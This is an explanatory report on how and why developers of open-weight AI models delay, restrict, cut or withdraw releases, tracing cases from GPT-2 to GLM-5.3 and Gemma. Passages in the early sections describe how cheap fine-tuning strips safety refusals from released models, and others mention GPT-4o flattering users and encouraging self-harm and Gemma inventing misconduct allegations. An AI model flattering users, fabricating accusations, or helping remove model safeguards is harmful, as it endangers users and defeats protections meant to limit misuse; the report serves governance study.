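# How and why developers of open AI models withhold or delay releases

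## What can a developer of open models hold back?

Most of the strongest artificial intelligence (AI) models run only on computers that their developers control, and customers use them through a website or a programming interface. Other developers publish the model itself, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run, study and change it. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in China do this, as do Mistral in France and, for some of their models, Meta, Google and OpenAI in the United States. Even these developers sometimes keep a finished model to themselves, publish it late, or publish a version with something missing, although no law compels them to.

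The practice goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in stages. It matters more now because downloadable models have come close to the best closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the average gap is about four months. A developer of open models may therefore have to decide how to handle a capability that closed developers encountered, and perhaps restricted, just months earlier.

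### Weights, checkpoints and degrees of openness

The main thing a developer publishes or holds back is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's help. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. The base model is the checkpoint saved before the developer trains the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

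That later work, called post-training, can greatly change a model's abilities. Z.ai built GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 on the same base model, and SemiAnalysis, a research firm, quotes the company as crediting all of GLM-5.3's gains to post-training. Those gains included a marked improvement in finding and exploiting software flaws. Checkpoints built from the same base model can therefore pose quite different risks, and a developer can release one and withhold the other.

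An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code, and has no restrictions on use. The press often calls both "open source", but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) considers the term inaccurate for most public models. Meta's Llama models, for instance, come with a restrictive licence and without their training code. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, asks for an account of the training data, but none of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined included one. One exception is a national model that a public consortium in Switzerland released with its weights, data and training code.

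In this sense nearly every open developer holds something back. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a study from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, explains why most of the debate is still about the weights. Outsiders need the data and code to rebuild a model from scratch, but they need only the weights to repurpose it.

### Why release is one-directional

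A developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close it again. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, calls open releases "one-directional" for this reason.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosts itself. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it published that August, which users were soon downloading more than three million times a month. A hosting site can take down a model's page, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual wrongdoers,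 but it doesn't remove copies that people have stored or posted elsewhere.

The developer also can no longer see what users do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) notes that a company hosting a model can update the safety filters, revoke a user's access, watch for patterns of abuse, and shut the system down. The company can do none of this with a copy on someone else's machine. The filters that screen requests and answers are usually separate programs, so a user who runs the model privately can leave them out.

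A model's refusals are part of its weights and are released with them, but users can remove them by fine-tuning, a short period of further training on chosen examples. Tse and colleagues report from earlier research that a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training. An attacker can prompt the model itself to write these examples instead of collecting them. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that users have already fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Some experimental defences withstand thousands of steps of such training, but running that many steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Users can also weaken refusals by accident when they fine-tune a model on ordinary data.

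How much danger this creates is less certain. Many users have neither the skill nor the wish to remove safeguards, and the largest models need expensive hardware to run, let alone to retrain. But one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and repost it, so nobody else has to repeat the work. The most durable protection seems to be leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this prevented adversarial fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also deprive the model of some useful abilities.

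A developer has a reason to wait before releasing a model's weights, because it can still release them later but cannot take them back once they are out. While the weights stay private, however, outside researchers cannot inspect them, organisations with sensitive data cannot run the model on their own premises, and speakers of small languages cannot adapt it to their needs.

### The gradient of release

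Developers have several options between secrecy and full publication. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) reviewed systems that developers had publicised from 2018 to 2022 and arranged these options in six levels. Solaiman works at Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts many of the world's open models.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with selected samples | Google's image generator Imagen |
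| Gradual or staged | Access that widens over a period | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use through the developer's own site or application | Midjourney's image generator |
| Cloud or programming interface | Use from other software, sometimes with fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | BigScience's BLOOM |

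The boundaries between levels are debatable. Bengio and colleagues, who use a later version of the scale, place BLOOM one step short of fully open because its licence restricts some uses. Staged release also fits awkwardly on the list, because it moves a model through the other levels over time. It gives the developer time to watch for misuse and study possible harms, which Solaiman estimates takes at least weeks and sometimes years. This depends on the developer keeping the model secure. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

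Developers can also restrict who gets access at a given level. Gated downloads require users to identify themselves, accept terms or get approval before they receive the weights. Solaiman regards gating as a barrier, but an unreliable one, because an approved user can pass the file on. The Institute for Security and Technology's *How Does Access Impact Risk* (2023) treats gated and non-gated downloads as separate levels of access.

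The scale is gradual for users, but the developer's control drops sharply at one point. Zhang places that point at the public release of the weights, because the developer can then no longer make any intervention that depends on hosting. Some companies now organise their decisions around this point. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that a policy DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026 requires separate approvals for hosted service and downloadable weights.

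*Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (Solaiman, 2025) distinguishes a model's availability from its accessibility, meaning what people can do with it once it is released. Downloadable weights are of little use to someone without the hardware or skill to run them, while a closed model with a simple interface may reach millions of people, including some with bad intentions. A release decision therefore has more influence over who controls a model than over how many people will use it.

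### Forms of restraint

A developer who decides against full publication has at least eight ways to act on the decision.

- No release: Google announced Imagen but gave outsiders no access to the model.
- Delay: Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, as reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).
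- Smaller sizes only: for most of 2019 OpenAI let the public download only the smaller versions of GPT-2.
- Base model omitted: OpenAI published gpt-oss only in versions that it had already trained to follow instructions and refuse.
- A capability removed: Microsoft (2025) supplied the voices for its speech model VibeVoice-Realtime in an embedded format, to reduce the risk of faked recordings, and asked users who wanted other voices to contact the company. Meta had earlier published its model Chameleon without image generation.
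- Gated access: Meta gave the weights of OPT-175B to researchers who applied for them.
- A licence that excludes countries: Tencent's licence for its video generator HunyuanVideo grants no rights in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea.
- Withdrawal after release: Microsoft published the speech model VibeVoice-TTS on 25 August 2025 and removed its code eleven days later.

These measures differ in how much they keep from the public. Keeping the largest version private withholds its abilities for as long as the file stays secure. Omitting the base model withholds much less, since users can train refusals out of the version they have. Anyone willing to ignore a licence can still get the file, and Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit prohibition. Excluding countries also conflicts with the Open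 Source Initiative's rule against discrimination between persons or groups. Withdrawing a model after release withholds the least. By the time Microsoft withdrew VibeVoice, users had copied it, and some put their copies back online.

### Self-censorship and how to recognise it

Self-censorship means choosing to withhold or reduce a release to avoid expected harm, blame or regulation, without a legal order to do so. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a developer is censoring itself, a court or ministry has forbidden the release, the model is late, or the company has decided it can earn more by selling access.

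Legal compulsion has so far been the least common reason for withholding models with dangerous capabilities. Zhang found in June 2026 that governments mostly required developers to be transparent about the risks of biological and cyber misuse, and did not prescribe particular safeguards. According to Mozilla, the United States debated a ban on open weights that summer and decided against it. Some cases are harder to classify as compulsion or choice. A developer who holds a model back because a rule may be coming is acting by choice. So is one who excludes Europe from a licence to avoid duties under an existing law, provided that the law would have allowed the release on conditions. In that case, though, the law has clearly made open release more burdensome.

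A release is late rather than withheld when the developer has not finished the weights or the preparations for publishing them. Outsiders often cannot tell which is the case. Mozilla's ranking of leading models uses one label for weights that a developer has promised but not released, whatever the reason.

Commercial motives are the hardest to rule out as a reason for withholding, because they also explain much of the openness. The Centre for Future Generations notes that companies may publish weights to turn a rival's product into a cheap commodity or to raise demand for something else they sell. A company that opened its models for these reasons can close them again when the reasons no longer apply, without considering safety. Solaiman found that developers kept back training code and similar components because of competition, intellectual property or fear of misuse, and outsiders cannot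 tell which reason applied just from seeing that a component is missing.

To judge why a developer withheld or delayed a release, a reader can reasonably start from what the developer said, consider what else would explain the same conduct, and look for a moment when the explanations predict different behaviour. Often the developer has made no statement. Casper and colleagues found no mention of staged deployment in the technical documentation of sixteen prominent open models, though some of the developers may have practised more restraint than they described. A stated reason is more credible when the developer also publishes a test that others can check, such as a test of marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible.

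Z.ai said it was delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because the model could find and exploit security flaws. It said it would use the time to test and strengthen safeguards while selected security partners worked with the model under controlled conditions. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes, from Reuters, a Concordia AI researcher who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as a reason to delay releasing weights.

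The delay has other possible explanations. The announcement also advertised the model, since it paired a warning about hacking skill with a benchmark score above those of two leading American systems. Axios reports that Z.ai trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities, the skill it was warning about. A delay before publishing the weights also leaves time to sell hosted access. Z.ai offered the previous model, GLM-5.2, to paying subscribers on 13 June 2026, according to Dataconomy, and released its weights on 16 June, according to CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models. Those three days are a rough baseline for a Z.ai release without a public safety warning, and the delay of GLM-5.3 was more than four times as long.

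Z.ai's later conduct supports its stated reason for the delay. It published the weights after the two weeks, under a licence that permits almost any use, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A company mainly interested in selling access would have had good reason to extend the delay. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, kept a lasting registration requirement for their models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control use of the weights after publication, but the delay still gave defenders time to repair flaws. Some doubt remains because the fullest later account, by Tse and colleagues, has Z.ai employees among its authors. Tse and colleagues also write that publication waited for "release preparations" as well as safety evaluations, so part of the two weeks may have been ordinary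 lateness.

Microsoft's conduct can be read in the same way. The company said that it had found people using VibeVoice-TTS against its stated intent, and at first said the project would stay disabled until it was confident that such use was no longer possible. It later dropped that condition from the notice. According to its *VibeVoice* (2025) page, Microsoft then released a speech generator with embedded voices in December 2025 and a speech recognition model in January 2026. It would hardly have released two more open speech models within five months if it had given up on them for commercial reasons. The choice of models fits a worry about imitated voices, but it cannot show whether Microsoft feared harm to the people imitated or blame for that harm.

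## How did withholding become an accepted practice?

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and held back the weights, it followed a pattern that OpenAI had set with GPT-2 seven years earlier. OpenAI described the model, said how it feared people might misuse it, and widened access in steps. Synced (2019), a technology news site, called the initial withholding unusual, and some researchers dismissed it as a publicity stunt. But within months, other developers were also holding back models.

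### GPT-2 as an experiment

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. Given an opening, the model could continue in coherent prose for a page or more, though even on familiar topics only about half of its attempts were reasonable. It came in four sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, it released only the smallest version, about a twelfth the size of the largest. It withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code.

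OpenAI warned that people might use such a model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and automate spam and phishing, but it reported no actual cases. Nearly a year before, its charter had predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce what it published. OpenAI also wanted to set an example. Researchers in biotechnology and computer security had long debated publishing findings that others could misuse, and OpenAI thought that AI researchers would eventually need norms of their own. It called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

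OpenAI also knew that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2. It expected withholding the model only to limit how many organisations could do so at first, and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. A replication some months later does not refute that claim.

OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model divided the field. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. It was responding to a common comparison with Photoshop, which had also made fakery easier. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published the day after the announcement, made a case for release on the ground that this side had so far received little careful thought, but did not claim to know which side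 was right. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some researchers saw a smart precaution and others a stunt. The announcement did bring OpenAI attention, but the nine months of outside research that followed suggests that attention was not its only aim.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Published alongside the weights |
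|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | A paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, for research on detection |
| 20 August | 774 million | A model legal agreement for sharing weights between organisations |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's output |

(OpenAI at first counted the three smaller versions as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

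In May OpenAI named the approach "staged release" and began sharing the two largest versions privately with partners in AI and security research. When deciding whether to release the 355-million-parameter version, it considered how easily people could get coherent text from it, how much human help that took, what legitimate demand existed, and how soon others would publish something similar. It concluded that many groups could already train a model this good, an early example of reasoning about marginal risk.

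### Other developers hold back too

Other developers in effect treated OpenAI's release schedule as a limit on their own releases, though they had no obligation to follow it. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet published a full-size version. Hugging Face had released a conversational demonstration based on GPT-2 in May but decided against releasing the large model. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI also withheld the large versions of GROVER, a model that generates fake news and helps to detect it. AI21 Labs, a start-up, published its text generator only in a 345-million-parameter size, which it described as equivalent to the public versions of GROVER and GPT-2.

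Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, left the fullest record of how someone outside a large laboratory came to accept the norm of withholding. His *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* describes a project that took about 200 hours and cost him 600 to 800 euros. Google covered the expensive part by giving him about a week of free use of a large cluster of its AI chips through a programme for researchers. Going by the dates on his essays, he announced on 6 June 2019 that he would publish the weights on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He argued that GPT-2 might push people to deal better with the misinformation they already saw online.

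In an hour-long conversation, three OpenAI researchers told Leahy about the model's possible dangers. He also learned that the company had debated its decision more than its public post suggested, but he still leaned towards release. He changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. A week after announcing his plan to release the model, Leahy wrote in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* that he stood by most of his original views but would keep the model private.

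Leahy's new argument was mainly about future models rather than GPT-2. Someone will eventually build a truly dangerous model, he wrote, and researchers need accepted safety norms before that happens. Careers and market share depend on publishing first, so anyone who delays for safety is at a disadvantage. If colleagues also ridicule those who delay, developers will compete by cutting precautions. Leahy therefore wanted researchers to respect one another's safety concerns, even those that later prove wrong, and to treat a delay for further evaluation as normal.

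This argument does not require the model to be dangerous, so it can support a norm before there is evidence of harm. For the same reason, it provides no way to tell whether a concern is sincere or merely convenient. A company that prefers to sell access could claim the same respect.

Leahy also gave up less by withholding his model than he first thought, because his copy was far weaker than the original. He reported this in his *Addendum* after OpenAI helped him check. On LAMBADA, which tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage, the copy's perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) was 109.47, against GPT-2's 8.63. Leahy doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest public GPT-2. He still kept it private because others might use it as a shortcut to a stronger one, and because publishing would undermine his message.

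On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *The Hacker Learns to Trust* suggested that because Leahy's model had failed, publicly showing restraint was the only option that would make him look good. The same commenter asked whether only well-funded organisations should have the best models. Another participant replied that Leahy's reasons were clear and hard to notice in advance, and that an hour with the high-status people at OpenAI should have changed his mind if he mainly wanted approval, but had not. Leahy called the decision mostly symbolic. It is still good evidence of what the norm meant to people who accepted it, but weak evidence that they would have given up much to uphold it.

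### The Brown University replication and the full release

A norm of withholding fails once a single capable group disagrees, a problem the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the unilateralist's curse. OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 20 August 2019 (OpenAI, *GPT-2*, 2019). A group at Brown University, made up of two master's students and two colleagues, disagreed with withholding the larger model and then published their own 1.5-billion-parameter model for anyone to download.

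In the accompanying post, *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being hard to replicate, yet two students with no experience of language modelling had matched many of its results. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, and less with slower methods, so a great many interested parties could do the same. They also cited the GROVER research, which had found that large language models were the best available tool for countering machine-written text, so publishing one would help defenders. Cohen told Analytics India Magazine, in *OpenAI's Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*, that release would let everyone join the conversation about security.

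The replication showed that the barrier was low, but publishing the model lowered it further, because a spammer no longer had to spend $50,000 and weeks of effort to replicate it. The students had also relied on other people's openness. Google donated the computing, as it had for Leahy, and most of the code and training settings came from GROVER, whose developers had kept the weights of their largest model private but let others use their code. Gokaslan and colleagues report that they tried several times to contact GPT-2's developers about technical details and failed. Leahy, who had announced his plan in advance, had heard from OpenAI almost immediately.

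OpenAI kept to its schedule and published the largest GPT-2 weights on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement. By then, others had released language models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI said it continued the staged release to give the field a complete test case, which suggests that by the end it valued the demonstration more than the secrecy.

OpenAI reported its findings in its release posts and in a technical report published in August and revised in November. It had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse, only some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that misuse was possible by fine-tuning GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material. The resulting models could generate propaganda for each ideology.

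OpenAI's partners at Cornell University tested how convincing GPT-2's text was. In an earlier experiment, 72% of one group of readers had judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had helped to select the GPT-2 samples. When the Cornell team then compared model sizes, readers gave the largest version a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter one. OpenAI could make this comparison only because it had kept the sizes separate. It treated the small gain over the 774-million-parameter version as a reason to release the largest.

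Detecting the models' output went less well. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a practical detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. In November, its own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI released the model's weights anyway, partly because detectors trained on a larger model's output work better.

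The finding about misuse is hard to interpret. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat, and it could not monitor how people used downloaded copies. The absence of known harm could mean that the fear was exaggerated, or that the model was still too unreliable to be worth misusing. OpenAI itself expected misuse to become more likely as such models became more coherent. There is also no way to compare the outcome with what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, writes that training a model of this class cost about $20 by 2024. He quotes Jack Clark, who was at OpenAI when it made the decision and later joined Anthropic, comparing forecasts of AI risk to financial trading, where an investor can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong.

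### What researchers thought in 2019

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers about publication while the largest GPT-2 weights were still private (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Between 16 September and 13 October 2019, they emailed 3,030 people who had published at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey.

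Most respondents favoured sharing all aspects of research openly, but 59% also supported "pre-publication review" for work with some chance of adverse impact. Asked what researchers must share every time, 84% named a high-level description of the methods and only 22% named the trained model. This gap helps explain why withholding could gain acceptance so quickly. A laboratory that published a paper but withheld the weights, as OpenAI had done in February, already met the obligation that most respondents recognised.

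Some of the other 78% may have thought release desirable but not always compulsory, so the figures don't show that they wanted developers to withhold models. The low response rate could also have biased the results if people with an interest in governance were more likely to reply. The survey covered review in principle, but not how long a delay respondents would tolerate or who should have the power to impose one. No comparable later survey seems to exist, so there is no good measure of how opinion has changed since capable models became available to download.

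### EleutherAI's case for release

OpenAI went further with GPT-3 in 2020, publishing a paper and selling hosted access but keeping the weights private. In response, Leahy and two others started EleutherAI that July as a chat server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. Stella Biderman later told US senators in a statement that the founders thought OpenAI's decision was stifling research on the capabilities, failures and biases of such models. The group released GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B in early 2022, each the largest open language model of its kind when it appeared.

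EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* explained in 2021 why the group favored releasing one and thought it safe. The main reason for release was that safety research needs large models, because some abilities emerge only at large sizes and researchers can study a model's internal workings only if they have its weights. GPT-3 had existed for some time without a catastrophe, so the group thought models of that size were clearly not a threat to the world. It saw an opportunity to learn from them before more dangerous ones arrived.

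The group also believed that OpenAI had done more than 99% of the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper, which showed that a simple design worked if a developer spent enough on it. OpenAI expected a lead of about six months at best, and companies in several countries had already built comparable systems. EleutherAI assumed that the most dangerous 1% of bad actors would cause nearly all the harm, and that no one could keep the technology from them. Leahy told VentureBeat that the cost of convincing digital content would keep falling whether or not his group released a model, so the group's main influence was in giving academics and others with few resources a model to study.

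Finally, EleutherAI regarded disinformation as a weakness in society that existed before language models. The group argued that hiding one tool would not fix it, just as nobody had dealt with faked photographs by banning Photoshop. It compared restricted access to security theatre. In its view, putting a model behind a commercial interface costs a large company almost nothing and lets it claim to contribute to safety, while troll farms and recommendation algorithms keep doing more serious harm.

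The argument about research is the strongest of these, because hosted access does not allow the same research. The 99% figure has no calculation behind it. The list of rival systems shows that large companies could replicate GPT-3, but it is little evidence about fraudsters with modest skills. *Who Does Withholding Delay* (Commey, 2026) separates sophisticated adversaries, who can find substitutes for a restricted model, from opportunistic ones, whose numbers grow when access becomes easy. EleutherAI reasons well about sophisticated adversaries but mostly ignores opportunistic ones. Its volunteers also found GPT-3 harder to match than their essay implied. Their GPT-NeoX-20B had 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

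EleutherAI would still withhold a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. This is consistent with Leahy's position in 2019. Both times, he and his colleagues considered their current model fairly harmless and were thinking about a later one. They treated this as a reason for restraint in 2019, but by 2021 they saw it as a reason to publish while publishing was still safe.

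### Research access at Meta

Meta tried a compromise in May 2022 with a set of models built to match GPT-3. In *OPT*, the paper presenting them, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) complained, much as EleutherAI had, that closed models prevented researchers from working on bias, toxicity and robustness. They argued that the whole research community should define what counts as risk or harm, and that it could do so only with models to study. Yet they let the public download only the versions with up to 66 billion parameters. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry had to apply for access to the full OPT-175B.

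This was more open than the release of GPT-3. Meta also published its training code and a logbook of everything that had gone wrong during training. But the application process limited access more effectively than it would have for GPT-2, because Meta had trained OPT-175B on 992 high-end chips and two students could not easily build their own version. Meta's tests also gave it some reason for caution. On a benchmark of social stereotypes, OPT-175B showed more bias than GPT-3 in seven of nine categories, probably because its training data included a lot of unmoderated discussion from social media.

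Meta used the same approach for the first LLaMA in February 2023, approving researchers case by case. This lasted only until March, when, according to CyberScoop, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan and copies spread quickly through file-sharing networks. Someone also asked Meta to link to the leaked files from its own code page. A Meta spokesperson responded that the company aimed to share its models with researchers so they could help evaluate them.

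The leak put those who followed the rules at a disadvantage. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, pointed out that bad actors would use the leaked weights while conscientious researchers would respect Meta's terms. A Stanford University team withheld the weights of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA it had fine-tuned to follow instructions, while it discussed the matter with Meta. The article concluded that openness would do more good overall, noting that earlier open models such as BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B had so far brought much more benefit than harm. That record covered weaker models over a short period, so it offered limited reassurance about later ones.

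Meta was also criticized despite restricting access to LLaMA. In June 2023, Hawley (2023) wrote to the company for a US Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology, asking how it had assessed the risk of releasing the model, what it had done to prevent abuse, and how it was changing its policies now that anyone could obtain LLaMA.

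## When does fear of scandal lead developers to cut or withdraw a model?

The developer of an open model tends to be blamed for its misuse, because the people who misuse it are numerous and often anonymous. The Senate letter about LLaMA, for example, was addressed to Meta, although Meta had not posted the leaked files. Blame also comes quickly, because anyone can ask a new model for something offensive and post a screenshot the same day. The screenshot embarrasses the developer even if the output has hurt no one.

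Rare, severe harms create less fear of scandal. Few people could show in public that a model helps to make a biological weapon, and responsible ones would not publish the proof. If fear of scandal drives restraint, we would expect developers to react more to embarrassing outputs than to rare catastrophic ones, and to act soon after a complaint, without waiting to measure the problem. We would also expect them to take the most care over the parts of a release that display their name, even if users can get the same outputs elsewhere. A developer worried mainly about harm would care more about whether the cut reduces it.

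The best-known cuts and withdrawals from 2019 to 2025 mostly fit this prediction. None of them concerned weapons or hacking; the clearest exception came later, when Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 in 2026. But people remember these cases because they were embarrassing, so the cases are poor evidence of how often fear of scandal makes developers hold back. What each developer left available is better evidence of its motives.

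### Capabilities removed before release

Microsoft released DialoGPT, a conversational model based on GPT-2, in November 2019. It trained the model on 147 million exchanges from Reddit, leaving out forums likely to contain offensive material and replies that matched a large blocklist (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019, *DialoGPT*). Microsoft published the weights in three sizes but withheld the decoding script, the code that turns the model's word probabilities into replies. A footnote in the paper gave "occasional toxic outputs" as the reason.

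A model cannot chat without decoding code, but such code is short and easy to write. On its project page, *DialoGPT* (2019), Microsoft offered its own decoding script and a live demonstration by invitation only, and said it was working on a decoding method that would prevent toxic replies. By January 2020 it was listing outsiders' decoding scripts on the same page. It also pointed readers there to a ten-line version by the Hugging Face team.

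Microsoft can hardly have expected to prevent much toxic text by leaving out a decoder script that it helped users to replace. But the omission did shift responsibility for the text to users. Zhang and colleagues wrote that "the onus of decoder implementation resides with the user", and that nobody should take inappropriate output to reflect the views of Microsoft or the researchers. More charitably, the omission may have been meant to deter only casual users. The researchers gave the study of offensive output as a major motive for the release, and anyone doing that research could easily supply the ten missing lines of code.

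Meta withheld image generation when it released Chameleon, a family of models that can read and produce any mixture of text and images. The versions released in June 2024, under a research-only licence, accepted images but produced only text (Meta, 2024). Meta gave no specific reason. It wrote that "risks remain" and that it hoped researchers would use the public versions to design ways of detecting and reducing those risks.

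Outsiders restored Chameleon's missing ability to generate images the following month. Chameleon represents an image as a sequence of tokens, the same kind of unit it uses for text, and its original training had included images. In *ANOLE*, Chern, Su and colleagues (2024) therefore left most of the 7-billion-parameter model unchanged and retrained only the part of its final layer that scores image tokens, fewer than 40 million parameters. The retraining used 5,859 images and took about 30 minutes on eight high-end chips. They published the new model, Anole, with their training code and data.

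Chern and colleagues presented sample pictures without any scores, so their work does not show how close Anole came to Meta's private version. Meta kept its name off the pictures by withholding that version, but the public still got an image generator, which Chern and colleagues warned they had not trained to generate images safely.

Stability AI went further and changed its model's training data. It had trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion, released from August 2022, on web images that included pornography and, as researchers later found, child sexual abuse. For version 2.0, released that November, the company filtered out adult images. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes Stability founder Emad Mostaque's explanation to users: "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model." A model that has learned to draw both can combine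 them, so the company had to remove one. The potential scandal and the potential harm were both serious, so it is hard to tell which moved the company.

Users accused Stability AI of censorship. Version 2.0 of Stable Diffusion was also worse at depicting celebrities and imitating living artists, which Mostaque attributed to a new text encoder, the component that interprets prompts. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology*, thought it reasonable to assume that the company also wanted to avoid lawsuits. Artnet News reported that some observers saw the changes as advance protection against legal claims.

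In response to these complaints, Stability AI loosened its filter, though it still excluded adult content. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the company said it had "listened to our users" and admitted that the filter had also removed a great many ordinary pictures of people. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues infer in *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) that Stability AI resumed training on adult images for its next major model, SDXL, released in July 2023, because SDXL's technical report gave no details of filtering and people again used the model widely for sexual content. Developers of open models can face criticism from users for removing too much and from the public for removing too little, and Stability AI seems to have given more weight to its users.

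### Withdrawals after release

In November 2022 Meta opened a public demo of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers. Scientists soon posted examples of fluent articles it had generated that contained false claims and invented references. Meta took the demo offline after three days, citing feedback from the community, but left the model's weights available for download. Anyone willing to run the model themselves could still generate such articles, but no longer on Meta's website.

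Google did much the same three years later with Gemma, its family of open-weight models. On 31 October 2025, US Senator Marsha Blackburn published a letter complaining that Gemma had invented accusations of sexual misconduct against her. Within hours, Google announced it was pulling Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models (Whitwam, *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint*, 2025). Google said it had not meant Gemma for factual questions from consumers (Android Authority, *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet*, 2025). Developers could still use the model through a programming interface, and the weights stayed in circulation.

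The timing of Gemma's withdrawal fits fear of scandal better than a new discovery about the model. Developers had known for years that language models invent facts, and there is no sign that Gemma became less accurate that week. But Google may have feared lawsuits as well as bad publicity. Outlook Business' *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* mentions a related lawsuit by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist about whom Gemma had also invented allegations.

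The removal did not satisfy Senator Marsha Blackburn. Her office published parts of a second letter, dated 21 November, in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025). She wrote that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma and that developers had built its weights into hundreds of applications outside Google's control. She added that Gemini, Google's main hosted model, did not invent allegations when asked the same question, which she took as proof that Google could have prevented Gemma from doing so.

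Blackburn was right that closing one website did not stop the model from spreading. Her comparison with Gemini is weaker, because a hosted product can rely on searches and filters that people who download Gemma can leave out. She told Google to shut its models down until it could control them. No developer can do that after releasing a model's weights, so removing the public page may be the most a company under this kind of pressure can do quickly.

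WizardLM, a research team based in Beijing, announced three models in *Introducing WizardLM-2* on 15 April 2024 and published the weights of two. Microsoft deleted both sets of weights within hours. In a post reproduced by Android Authority, the team apologised and said it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a required step in a release process that was new to it. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* quotes a report that Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board must approve every model before publication.

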